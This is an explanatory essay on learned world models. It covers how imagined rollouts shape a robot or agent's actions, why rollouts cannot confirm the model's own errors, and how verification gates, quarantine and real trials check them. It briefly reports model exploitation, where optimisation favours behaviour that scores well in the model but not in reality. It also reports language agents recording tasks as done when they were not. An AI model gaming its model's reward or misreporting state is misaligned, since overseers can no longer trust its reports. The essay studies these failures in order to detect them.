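# How learned world models confirm their own errors, and the checks that keep imagined experience from governing real actions

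## World models, imagined experience and the ways it reaches real actions

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next in an environment, given the current situation and an action. Robots, game-playing programs and software agents use such models to test actions without carrying them out. As early as 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry "working models" of the world in their minds and use them to anticipate events. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one.

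Agents use imagination because real trials are slow, costly or dangerous. Testing a robot takes hardware and people's time, and a general-purpose robot needs tests in a combinatorial number of settings, as the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) points out. Safety tests are harder still. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) simulated what a robot does when told to grab a block quickly with a human hand in the way. In the simulated video the gripper touched the hand, and the team then reproduced the behaviour with props.

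A real trial can also destroy the situation it was meant to test, as when it breaks a piece of crockery. In *COUNTERMEM*, Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026) make this point about software agents, for which trying one alternative can alter the state needed to compare it with another.

### A push and a cup

A robot arm has to fetch a plate from behind a cup of coffee on a kitchen table. It can push the cup aside, but the push might tip the cup over.

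The current state consists of the positions of the cup, plate and gripper, and how full the cup is. The robot can't observe any of this directly, so it computes an internal state from camera images and its own past actions. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that an internal state can be good enough to predict reward and still lack a variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe one. For example, an opaque cup looks the same from the side whether it is full or empty.

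The action might be a ten-centimetre push to the left at a certain speed. The world model takes the state and action and predicts the next state, in which the cup is upright and ten centimetres further left. *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as drawing the next state *s′* from a probability distribution *p(s′ | s, a)*. Many models also predict a reward, a number that scores the step against the goal. In this example, a plate in the gripper earns +1, a spill −10 and anything else 0. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions.

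The model produces a rollout when it repeatedly uses its own predicted state as the next input, for example to predict the results of pushing, withdrawing, reaching and then grasping. Only the starting point comes from the camera. Rollouts are called imagined experience when an agent uses them as if they were experience.

To compare rollouts the agent needs one number for each. The return adds up the rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

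*G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …*

With γ = 0.9, a plate grasped on the fourth step is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, while a spill on the first step incurs the full penalty of 10. If a spill ends the attempt, the push is worthwhile only if the chance of a spill is below roughly 7 per cent. A model that estimates the chance at 4 per cent when it is actually 10 per cent leads to the wrong decision, even though most people would call its forecast decent.

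A failure hypothesis is a claim that a given action will fail in a given way ("this push will tip the cup") or a proposed cause for a failure already seen ("it tipped because the gripper touched it near the rim"). A false alarm occurs when the model predicts that the cup will tip but it would in fact have slid, and a false clearance occurs when the model predicts a slide but the cup would tip.

A false clearance is exposed when the robot pushes and the push goes wrong, but a false alarm goes unnoticed because the robot never tries a push that would have been fine. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) gives a small real example of false clearance from a text-based household game. When the agent tried to take a soap bottle from a bin, the model predicted success, but the game returned "Nothing happens." The model had overgeneralised from similar pick-ups that had worked.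 Models of physical systems can make the same mistake because, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes, safety-critical failures may never appear in a fixed set of training data.

### The Dyna loop

The practice of mixing real and simulated experience goes back to Dyna, an architecture that Richard Sutton set out in 1990 and 1991. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described a single process that works alternately on the world and on a learned model of it. The version known as Dyna-Q runs roughly like this:

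1. The agent acts in the real world and observes the next state and the reward.
2. It updates its estimates of which actions are good.
3. It updates its world model from the same observation.
4. It picks a situation and an action, takes the model's predicted result, and applies the update from step 2 as though that result had happened. It repeats this a number of times and goes back to step 1.

For the cup, that might mean one real push and then fifty imagined ones, each adjusting the policy by the same rule. The abstract of Sutton's 1991 paper, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, allows for planning with "ofttimes incorrect world models". Step 1 protects Dyna against the models' errors, because every turn of the loop brings in a new real observation. Several current systems run the imagined part for a very long time before they get another real observation.

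They also keep larger stores of experience. A replay buffer holds past steps (state, action, reward, next state) so that training can reuse them. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) proposes an iterative procedure centred on such a store. The agent acts in the real environment, saves every action and observation, retrains the model on them, improves the policy inside the model and repeats the cycle.

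Different families of world models predict different things. A latent world model compresses each observation into a short list of numbers and predicts the next list. Rollouts therefore take little compute, but nobody can look at the list and see whether the cup is standing. A video world model predicts camera frames, which a person can watch, but the frames may look convincing even when the physics is wrong. In one of the Gemini Robotics Team's generated videos, a new object appears while the gripper is handling a different one.

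Language-based world models describe the next situation in text. *Memphis* (2026) is a simulated trial for an agent that deals with workers and shops. The language model GPT-6.1 Sol simulates everything outside the agent, including traffic and the passage of time. Its instructions forbid it to invent a shop or a price, to skip a setback because the agent's plan is good, or to add one to punish a plan.

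A world model's predictions do no harm until something acts on them. Wang and colleagues distinguish three uses of a world model in decision making: learning from imagination, planning, and evaluation. In agents built on language models, imagined experience can also reach actions through memory, because these agents write down conclusions and read them back later.

### Policy training

In an early demonstration, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside a learned model of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. They first recorded 10,000 rounds of random play and used them to train the model to predict the next frame, in compressed form, and whether the player would die. They then trained the controller, which was small, with 1,088 parameters. In the real game, it survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, well above the 750 needed to solve the task.

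The modern version is Dreamer 4. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it to obtain diamonds in Minecraft using only recorded play. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Their discount factor is 0.997, so a reward a thousand steps away still counts for about 5 per cent of its value. In the last phase of training, the large network that makes the predictions stays frozen. Each rollout starts from a recorded real situation, the policy head (a small output network) picks the actions, and the model's own reward head scores the imagined steps. Training updates only the policy head and a value head, which estimates the return still to come.

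This route changes the policy's weights, so the rollouts still have an effect after a developer deletes them. Wang and colleagues note that a policy may keep biases from imagined experience even when it no longer consults the model. A robot that learned in imagination to push cups briskly will go on doing so, and no record links the habit to the rollouts that produced it. The reward head is a poor check because it is part of the world model's network. Recordings held back from training and real trials of the finished policy are better checks. The trials also expose model exploitation, where optimisation has favoured behaviour that scores well in the world model but worse in reality.

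### Planning

Planning can leave the policy unchanged. When the agent has to decide, it simulates several sequences of actions, a critic scores the outcomes against the goal, and the agent carries out the best sequence. For the cup, it might compare a slow push, a fast push and lifting the cup by its handle. *ParallelWorld* (2026) does this for manipulation tasks by turning each candidate movement into a text prompt, from which an image generator draws the predicted result. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) goes further by using one model to propose the actions, generate their visual results and evaluate them. This design is compact, but it is also the most prone to self-confirmation, which means treating a model's rollouts as evidence for that model's own predictions.

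Being able to simulate outcomes does not necessarily improve an agent's decisions. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that agents with access to a world model hesitated, over-analysed and misread the simulations.

Planning changes the next action, but the imagined alternatives are lost unless someone logs them. The prediction for the chosen action can be compared with what happened only after the robot has acted, and the predictions for the rejected actions can never be checked this way. *DreamLedger* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) keeps such a log for a robot arm much like the one in the kitchen. The system freezes an object's predicted position before the push, then compares it with the actual position once the wrist camera sees the object again.

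Before the push, the best available check is often another look, which must be real rather than imagined. *ParallelWorld* points out that a learned model asked to imagine what a new observation will reveal would have to infer the information the agent is seeking. For example, the robot cannot find out how much coffee is in the cup by imagining a look inside.

### Testing before deployment

Here the world model replaces real-world tests of a policy. The policy chooses an action after each imagined observation, the world model generates the next observation, and a judge counts the successes. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) defines the goal as agreement between each policy's success rate in the world model and its success rate in reality. A common measure is the correlation between the two rates across a set of policies.

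The Gemini Robotics Team compared eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, using eight-second rollouts that people scored. The video model ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates, so in these paired comparisons it wrongly predicted failure more often than it wrongly predicted success. Including further tests with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, the team ran more than 1,600 real trials to find out how far it could trust the video model.

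*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) replaced the human scorers with GPT-5. Across six policies, with 90 sessions each, predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.983, but that correlation rests on only six data points. The set-up was also easier in one respect, because the model received each policy's sequence of actions, so the policies never had to react to imagined frames. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) cautions that such agreement depends on the policies tested, and that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a controller that visits new states.

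This route produces a score, which may determine which policy runs on a real robot. People can watch the generated videos, and a sample of real trials can show whether the ranking holds. A second model can also judge the videos. Wang and colleagues say that all such evaluation requires an evaluator sufficiently independent of the system under test and simulated conditions that cover the ones that matter. If the simulator's training footage contains very few spilled drinks, a judge trained on the same footage would probably miss the same spills.

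### Memory

A language agent can change its behaviour without changing its weights. In Reflexion, one of the methods that *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) compares, the agent writes a short diagnosis after each attempt, and the system puts it at the start of the next prompt. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a store returns past failures, constraints and risk hints to the planner. Suppose the kitchen robot imagines a spill and notes "the blue cup tips when pushed". Because of that note, the robot then avoids the blue cup, even if nobody has ever pushed it.

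*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that agents rely on how confidently a stored note is worded and pay little attention to its source. It also reports that a note can lose its hedges when the system condenses its memory. For example, "might tip, going by one rollout" could become "tips".

Unlike weights, a note can be inspected by anyone who can read it, provided it records its provenance, meaning where it came from and what supports it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) calls for every memory entry to include its source type, time, author, supporting evidence, confidence and later revisions. Without these, a later checker has only the note's text to go on. That checker may be a person, as in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which describes a background process that proposes changes to memory and cannot commit them without leaving a trail that people can see.

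Pu and colleagues use a program to check corrections. After a failed action, their system tries small edits from a copy of the same starting state and stores an edit only if it measurably improves the result. A typical failure is a database query that should find people who are at least 18 but asks for ages above 18. Each record holds the situation, the original and improved actions, the check results, the conditions for reuse and a tally of how reuse has gone. Their "world model" is a test suite, proof checker or solver, so the stored outcome is a computed fact, but no such tool exists for tasks like making coffee.

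### Gates and quarantine

A verification gate is a rule that blocks an imagined result from training, memory or action until it passes a stated check. For the kitchen robot, the rule could be that it must look into the cup before making a fast push, rather than rely on a rollout alone.

*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) applies this kind of check before actions that change something. The language model states what the action should achieve, lists concrete ways it could fail, and only then gathers evidence. The order matters because a model that raises and checks concerns at the same time tends to raise those that look easy to settle. The robot would therefore list "cup full", "table wet" and "handle caught on the plate" before it moved the camera. The weakness is that the same model proposes the action and lists the possible failures,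 so it may miss a danger outside its experience.

Quarantine means storing imagined experience apart from real experience and restricting its use until a check has verified it. The fifty imagined pushes would go into a separate store. They could suggest which push to try next, but they could not enter the replay buffer as real pushes, and no rollout could add "this cup slides safely" to memory. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) applies a related separation to text by requiring every claim the language model derives to link to a passage of source material. That rule keeps observation and inference apart, but it does not test whether the inference is right. For the cup, the test is a real push, and its result applies only to that cup, at that speed, with that much coffee in it.

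## How a world model comes to confirm its own mistaken predictions

Suppose the kitchen robot's world model overestimates the friction between the cup and the table. Real cups of this kind usually slide when the gripper pushes them, but in the model they usually tip. The error can turn into an apparent finding in four steps:

1. The model predicts that the push will tip the cup, and the agent writes this down as a failure hypothesis.
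2. To check the hypothesis, the agent simulates the push in the same world model, perhaps a hundred times.
3. The cup tips in most of the rollouts.
4. The agent marks the hypothesis as confirmed, and from then on its planner, training process or memory treats it as something learned from experience.

The mistake lies in the last step. The wrong friction value produced both the hypothesis and the rollouts, so they were bound to agree. The robot never touched the cup, so all four steps would have gone the same way even if the real cup would have slid.

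### What rollouts can and cannot show

An observation supports one claim over another when it is more probable under the first claim than under the second. Let *p* be the real chance that this push tips the cup, and *q* the chance in the world model. The model generates every rollout using *q*, and *p* plays no part. So for a set of rollouts *D* from a given model *M*:

*P(D | p, M) = P(D | M)*, whatever the value of *p*

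Bayes' rule gives the effect on the odds between two candidate values of *p*, such as 10 per cent and 80 per cent:

*new odds = old odds × P(D | p = 0.1, M) / P(D | p = 0.8, M)*

The two probabilities in the fraction are equal, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however many rollouts the model generates. Even when the model is accurate and its rollouts match reality, they aren't evidence that it is accurate.

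The model learned from real data, so its predictions contain some information about real cups, and if the training footage included many pushes of similar cups, *q* deserves to be taken seriously. But that information was in the model before the first rollout. The real dynamics shape the training data, the training data shape the model, and the model generates the rollouts. According to the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, no step in such a chain can add information about the dynamics that the previous step lacked. The agent may therefore count its training data once, by trusting *q* to some degree, but it makes an error if it counts the same data again with every rollout.

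Simulation is still useful. A rollout computes what a one-step model predicts forty steps ahead, which can't be read directly from the model, and running more rollouts gives a more precise estimate of *q*. The agent may need these results, but they only show what the model implies, not whether it has the friction right.

### A hundred rollouts against ten real pushes

In this constructed example, the push actually tips the cup 10 per cent of the time, but the model predicts 80 per cent. The agent runs 100 rollouts in the model and counts 80 failures. Someone then lets the robot make ten real pushes, and the cup tips once.

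A common way to express the uncertainty in such counts is the Wilson interval, a range of plausible values for the underlying rate. For an observed failure rate *p̂* in *n* trials it is:

*[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)*

with *z* = 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The formula assumes that the trials are independent and all have the same chance of failure.

| Trials | Failures | 95% interval | Contains the true 10%? |
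|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rollouts | 80 | 0.71 to 0.87 | No |
| 10,000 rollouts | 8,000 | 0.79 to 0.81 | No |
| 10 real pushes | 1 | 0.02 to 0.40 | Yes |
| 100 rollouts and 10 real pushes, pooled | 81 | 0.65 to 0.81 | No |

The interval from the rollouts, 0.71 to 0.87, is a sound estimate of *q*, and it contains the model's 80 per cent. The error is to read it as an estimate of *p*. More rollouts make this worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong number and looks more authoritative. The real pushes do estimate *p*, though with a wide interval.

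The pooled row shows what happens if the agent stores all its experience together without marking which items it imagined. The ten real pushes alone favour a spill rate of 10 per cent over one of 80 per cent by about 95,000 to 1. But they barely shift the pooled result, because the hundred rollouts, if mistaken for real pushes, appear to favour 80 per cent by about 10⁵⁹ to 1. The robot would need about 120 real pushes, with one spill in every ten, to cancel out those rollouts. After 10,000 rollouts it would need about 12,000.

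Whether the error matters depends on the stakes. If the cup holds water, the penalty for a spill might be 2 points rather than the 10 used earlier for coffee, while a plate grasped on the fourth step is still worth about 0.73. The push is then worth making if the chance of a spill is below about 0.27. Its expected return is about +0.46 at the true rate but about −1.45 at the model's rate, so the robot goes round the cup every time and gives up a good option. Ten real pushes aren't quite enough to show that the spill rate is below the threshold, because their interval reaches 0.40. Forty pushes with four spills would give an interval of 0.04 to 0.23, wholly below the threshold.

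### Why false alarms last

The robot in this example predicts a spill, so it never pushes and never gets the results that would correct the prediction.

Organisation theorists have described the same trap in people and institutions, which often seem averse to risk and change. Observers tend to attribute this to character or culture, but *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) explores how it could arise because adaptive processes repeat actions that have succeeded. An option that begins badly is repeated less often, which leaves fewer chances to discover that the bad start was luck. Denrell and March called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards won't sit on a cold one either.

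Denrell states in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that learners that pursue options they rate highly and avoid options they rate poorly will correct overestimates but not underestimates. For example, suppose a robot with no world model makes two trial pushes and never pushes again if either one spills. If the true spill rate is 10 per cent, 19 per cent of such robots will abandon a push that was worth making and never discover their mistake. If the true rate is 60 per cent, 16 per cent will get through both trials without a spill and keep pushing, but six in ten of their later pushes will spill, which will correct their overestimate.

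The unlucky 19 per cent saw a real spill. A world model can cause the same avoidance without a real spill, and its rollouts make the belief behind that avoidance look well supported. Later training on those rollouts can strengthen the belief further.

Denrell extends the theory to partial avoidance, in which learners merely take a smaller sample of an option they believe to be worse. A robot that pushes a cup once a month would therefore still correct its error, but slowly, and its predictions might get worse between pushes. Meyer and Zwiebel (2007), in *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, analyse a decision-maker who accepts or rejects a series of opportunities. Each acceptance adds to a stock of information that makes later judgements more precise, and each rejection returns that stock to a baseline. Something similar could happen in a kitchen if the crockery, table surface or gripper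 pads change while the robot isn't pushing anything. Their model doesn't predict simple lock-in, though, because past acceptances have two informational effects that can oppose each other.

Such a learner can settle into what game theory calls a self-confirming equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine's *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993) defines this state by two conditions. Each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct along the path that play takes. Beliefs about moves that nobody makes can be false, and the players see nothing that contradicts them, however often they repeat the game.

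The robot's case is simpler, with one agent and a table instead of opponents, but both conditions still hold. Going round the cup is the best response if the robot expects an 80 per cent chance of a spill from pushing it, and everything the robot predicts about going round the cup comes true. A developer who scored the world model on the robot's own recent experience might find no errors, because that experience contains no pushes. Good accuracy on the actions an agent takes is very weak evidence of accuracy on the actions it has ruled out.

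The later paper *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) calls such false beliefs about untaken paths "superstitions" and applies the idea to economic policy. The Lucas critique is the warning that a relationship estimated under one policy may break down under another. The paper traces both problems to a false belief about what would happen off the current path, but finds that the belief's impact differs between the two. For the robot, it matters whether a false belief encourages or discourages a new action, because only taking the action produces results that can refute the belief.

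This is why false clearances tend to be shorter-lived. If the model gives a 10 per cent chance of a spill and the truth is 80 per cent, the first push will probably cause a spill and expose the error. Small errors take longer to expose. In the earlier example the model estimated 4 per cent when the truth was 10, and one spill in ten pushes is only about 1.4 times as likely under the true rate as under the model's. The robot must also notice the spill and be able to learn from it. When the coffee is scalding and a person is nearby, letting the robot act isn't an acceptable way to find the mistake.

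A designer who fears the second kind of error will reasonably accept more of the first. But these false alarms will accumulate unnoticed unless the agent occasionally tests a prediction it would otherwise follow, for instance by randomly auditing actions it has refused.

### Asking a simulator to confirm a guess

So far the agent has asked the model a neutral question about what happens after a push. An agent that writes its own simulation requests can make the problem worse by including the answer it expects in the request.

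*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026) contains evidence of this, as part of a broader test of whether agents benefit from a simulator. The researchers tested nine vision-language models, which take both images and text, from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. They gave the models four interactive tasks: crossing a grid without falling into a hole, navigating a scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes onto target squares in the puzzle game Sokoban. They also used four sets of questions to test spatial reasoning about pictures.

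In one condition the agent was not told that a simulator existed. In another it could choose to use one, and in a third its instructions required it to simulate each action before taking it. The table gives average success rates on the interactive tasks.

| Model | No simulator | Optional | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% |
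| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% |

Optional access to the simulator helped two models slightly, made no difference to one and hurt six, while compulsory use hurt all nine. In the interactive tasks, the simulator was a copy of the real environment and accurately predicted the result of each action, so prediction errors can't explain these results. The agents still did worse with it, often by replanning repeatedly without making progress.

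Part of the fall under compulsory use may be due to the limit of 15 turns per attempt. In the published algorithm, a simulated step uses up a turn just as a real one does, so an agent that simulates more has fewer turns left to act. The researchers see no meaningful difference in step counts between conditions, but in their own figures GPT-4o-mini averages 9.3 steps without the simulator and 14.4 with compulsory use. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may handle a simulator better.

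The picture questions come closer to self-confirmation because the simulator was Wan2.1, a learned video generator that draws whatever a text request describes. Most models hardly used it. GPT-5 never did, while the two Llama models called it on about 37 per cent of questions, and accuracy barely changed for any model. When the generator helped, it was mostly by confirming a correct first guess. When the first guess was wrong, a request to confirm it could "lock in the error", because the generator produced a plausible picture of the wrong guess. In the kitchen example, a request for "a video of the cup tipping over when the gripper pushes it" will produce a spill from almost any competent generator, whereas a request for "a video of the gripper pushing the cup" leaves the outcome open.

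The researchers read 60 cases by hand to draw up categories of help and harm, then had GPT-4o label the rest. GPT-4o's main label matched the human one in about 82 per cent of those same 60 cases. The researchers did not run an experiment that varied only the wording of the request, so the locking-in effect is only a plausible interpretation of the failures.

One proposed remedy is for the agent to list rival explanations, simulate each one and keep the one whose predictions best match what it has observed. Suppose a cup has tipped over and a robot has to find the cause. The gripper may have touched the cup near the rim, which should tip it on contact, or the base may have caught on the edge of the plate, which should let the cup slide a little first. The robot can compare both predictions with its camera recording of the spill.

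The recording is real evidence, and the simulations only indicate how probable it would be under each explanation. This limits the method, which the study proposes but does not test. If the world model has the friction wrong, it may rank the explanations wrongly. The agent also can't choose an explanation it never lists. And for a push that nobody has made, there is no recording to compare with the simulations, so simulating several outcomes may give the agent more possibilities to consider without showing which one is right.

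### False states in a language agent's history

A language agent can also confirm its own error without any explicit check. It writes down what it expects an action to change, rereads that text as part of its history before the next action, and then reasons as if the expectation were true.

*Grounded Iterative Language Planning* (Song and Cai, 2026) describes a typical case. An agent is working through six tasks. At the third step it records task 3 as completed, although the environment still lists it as pending. It then tries task 5, which depends on task 3, and the environment rejects the action. To explain the rejection, the agent adds three more false claims about the state, and it runs out of time.

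The hallucinated-state rate is the share of an agent's claimed status changes that disagree with what its action really did. Propagation depth is the average number of later steps that build on a false claim before the agent recovers or the attempt ends. For a language agent that replans as it goes, the hallucinated-state rate was 20.5 per cent and the propagation depth was 2.45 steps.

Their method, called Hybrid-WM in the current version of the paper and GILP in the first, adds a second world model. This is a small neural network that learns from examples which changes each action causes. Before the agent answers, its prompt includes the network's predictions. The agent then chooses an action and lists the changes it expects, and a consistency gate compares that list with the network's using the Jaccard index:

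*number of changes on both lists / number of changes on either list*

Below 0.30, the agent receives a message listing the disagreements and must revise or justify its answer. A separate gate prompts it to reconsider actions the network rates as risky.

With the full method, the hallucinated-state rate fell to 7.9 per cent and propagation depth to 1.51 steps. Success rose from 66.8 to 83.8 per cent overall, and from 47.1 to 75.8 per cent on tasks of more than ten steps. The consistency gate caught about 83 per cent of hallucinations. It fired on about 22 per cent of steps, and a single revision resolved about 93 per cent of those cases. The gate can miss predictions that are only partly right, since an agent that predicts one real change and one invented change scores 0.5 against a correct network and passes.

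Most of the improvement came from giving the agent better information before it committed itself, rather than from the consistency gate. The hallucinated-state rate was 20.5 per cent without the network and 10.8 per cent with the network's predictions in the prompt but the gate switched off. Correcting at every step lowered the rate further, to 6.7 per cent, but used more text per success and brought slightly fewer successes.

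These results come mainly from a program that imitates a language agent. Song and Cai set its error rates using five real attempts by GPT-4o-mini on one of their four benchmarks and scaled them for the other three. The program also draws at random whether a correction works, so its success rates partly reflect its designers' assumptions about corrections. In live runs with GPT-4o-mini, the method did lower the hallucinated-state rate across the four benchmarks, from 17.6 to 3.5 per cent, and used about 20 per cent more text. Success was 100 per cent with and without the method, so those runs can't show whether fewer false claims lead to more finished tasks.

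On the less orderly problem of following links through a large knowledge graph, the live agent's rate stayed high, at 79.7 per cent with the method and 88.8 per cent without it. The first version's test on 12 such tasks found no statistically significant benefit (*p* = 0.38).

The network can be a useful check even if it plans poorly. The simplest one completed only 50.9 per cent of tasks when it planned alone, yet the combined system reached 76.8 per cent. But the network must learn from something other than the agent's own claims. Here it had an unusually good source, the benchmarks' true state changes. For the kitchen robot, the equivalent would be a set of real pushes and their results. A network trained on the agent's imagined pushes would probably reproduce the agent's mistakes, and the gate would then detect no disagreement between the two lists.

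## How prediction errors grow and why optimisation finds them

The kitchen robot's world model had the friction wrong before its first rollout. Errors like this often begin in the training data, which can't show every cup on every surface. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, tested how far gaps in the data explain a world model's mistakes. They define hallucination as output that looks fluent and plausible but has drifted from what would really happen.

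For this test, the researchers needed complete control over the training data, so they built a dataset called MMBench2. It holds 427 hours of video from 65,600 attempts at 210 simulated control tasks, ranging from robot manipulation to arcade games. It also records every action and reward, and each task has a live simulator. The researchers trained a 350-million-parameter model, similar in design to Dreamer 4, on 200 of the tasks and held back the other ten.

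Hansen and Wang distinguish three kinds of hallucination. In perceptual hallucination, the model misrepresents the scene before it predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, for example, it may put the agent and the goal in the right places but reproduce the walls of a maze in its training data. A kitchen model might draw a tall glass as a squat mug.

In action-marginalised hallucination, the prediction barely depends on the action, so the model generates much the same video for a gentle push and a hard shove. The researchers detect this by shuffling the actions between examples and checking whether the model's error rises. This failure would especially mislead the robot, because it runs the model to compare pushes. In scene-diverging hallucination, something physically implausible happens as the rollout goes on, such as the ball in Pong teleporting back into play after a point.

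The researchers mapped four tasks and found that hallucination was concentrated in situations that were rare in the training data. They also derived three warning signals from the model, such as how much its predictions vary between random seeds. Each signal's correlation with rollout error had a magnitude of about 0.80 on 9,000 held-out sequences. The number of training frames for a task was a poor guide to which rollouts would be no better than repeating the last frame, scoring only 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Thousands of frames of the same few situations may leave large gaps, so good coverage requires variety as well as volume.

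If gaps cause hallucination, filling them should reduce it. Hansen and Wang searched the world model for action sequences that produced a strong warning signal, carried them out in the live simulator and trained on the actual results. They collected 50 attempts per task this way and compared the results with other ways of collecting the same number. The table gives planning scores on the ten held-back tasks. The maximum score is 1, and random actions score 0.118.

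| Data for further training | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Targeted by warning signal | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All of these combined | 0.390 |

Targeted collection came within about 10 per cent of expert data without needing an expert. Training on random actions made the model's video predictions far more accurate, but plans made with the model scored lower than before. The scores rest on three episodes per task, so part of the drop may be chance. But Hansen and Wang point out that planning towards a goal involves a narrow range of situations that random actions may never reach. They also leave open whether the results hold for models with billions of parameters or for real robots.

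### How errors grow over a rollout

During training, a model often predicts each step from a real recorded state. In a rollout it has to start from its own last prediction. If that prediction put the cup a millimetre too far left, the next one begins from the wrong place and adds an error of its own. In simplified form, the bound in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) is:

*eₜ ≤ L × eₜ₋₁ + ε*

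Here *eₜ* is the error after *t* steps and *ε* is the largest error the model makes in one step from a correct state. *L*, the Lipschitz constant, is the most by which one step of the model can multiply the distance between two starting states. The first term is therefore the old error, magnified or shrunk, and the second is the new error. Starting from a correct state, the bound after *H* steps is:

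*e_H ≤ ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))*

If the one-step error is a millimetre, the total error with *L* = 0.9 stays below a centimetre, however long the rollout. Over 40 steps, it can reach 4 centimetres with *L* = 1 and 44 centimetres with *L* = 1.1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this kind of analysis to a 2018 paper by Asadi and colleagues, and *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the same three cases for latent models.

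These are upper limits, and real errors may be much smaller. Small differences in speed tend to disappear as a sliding cup comes to a halt, while a tiny difference decides which way a cup balanced on its rim falls. A single *L* for the whole kitchen has to be large enough to cover the balanced cup. But ε will probably rise above its usual value once a rollout drifts into situations that the training data barely cover, which is one reason many methods keep rollouts short.

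Errors grow similarly outside robotics. *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* (2026) reports a test in which models predicted the condition of intensive-care patients over eight steps, with each model taking as input its own earlier predictions and the doses the patients had actually received. The error of the paper's own model, PhysioWorld, rose from 8.52 to 10.28. Two general forecasting models, the best of the outside competitors at the first step, lost roughly a third of their advantage over repeating the last value.

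Another method's error grew slowly because its predictions had collapsed towards the average patient. Slow error growth alone therefore doesn't show that long rollouts are safe, because the model may have stopped distinguishing between cases.

How fast errors grow also depends on what the model predicts. *SkyJEPA* (2026) compared two models of a quadrotor drone. Around the thirtieth step, the error in position and orientation was growing by about 0.14 per step for the model that predicted the drone's state directly, and by about 0.06 for the model that predicted a latent representation.

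When a world model makes its predictions in text, the error can be a single false statement. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment that planted a fabricated fact in a model's representation of the current state. The fabrication persisted when the model based each prediction on the previous one. Its effect faded with a method that reasons towards a distant state without feeding predicted states back into the model. The language agent that wrongly recorded a task as completed had a similar problem.

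### Motion without forces

Compounding describes how errors grow, but not what the model has failed to learn. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* that world models continue movements kinematically, using only position, velocity and acceleration. A dynamic description would include the mass, friction and contact that produce the motion. In the kitchen, a kinematic model would predict that the cup slides equally far across dry wood and a wet tray.

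Researchers tested DreamerV3, an earlier model in the Dreamer line, on a simulated two-legged walker. They set the friction at 13 levels from 0.1 to 1.7, where 1.0 is normal. In the physics simulator, the walker's average reward fell from about 650 at a friction of 0.5 to about 200 at 0.1, because it could no longer keep up its gait. At each level, the world model received five observations and predicted the rest of a 64-step rollout.

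The researchers then measured how far each new state departed from the state expected at constant velocity. In the physics simulator, the departures grew as friction fell, with a slope of −0.220 on logarithmic scales (95 per cent interval −0.301 to −0.142). In the imagined rollouts, the slope was −0.009 (95 per cent interval −0.096 to 0.082), so the model showed no detectable response to friction. It did respond when the researchers added noise to the walker's joint positions.

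"Kinematic" is a slightly odd label for this result. In 16-step rollouts, the imagined walker departed from constant velocity about 180 times as much as the simulated one, so its motion was hardly a simple extrapolation. The only evidence for the label is that the imagined walker did not respond to friction.

One control bears directly on Hansen and Wang's explanation. A model trained only at normal friction can't be expected to respond to changes in friction, so Schäfer and colleagues trained another on the full range. Its slope was still flat, at −0.026, compared with −0.114 for real physics under the matching policy. This suggests that a lack of varied data is not the whole problem.

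I would not count this as a refutation of the coverage account.

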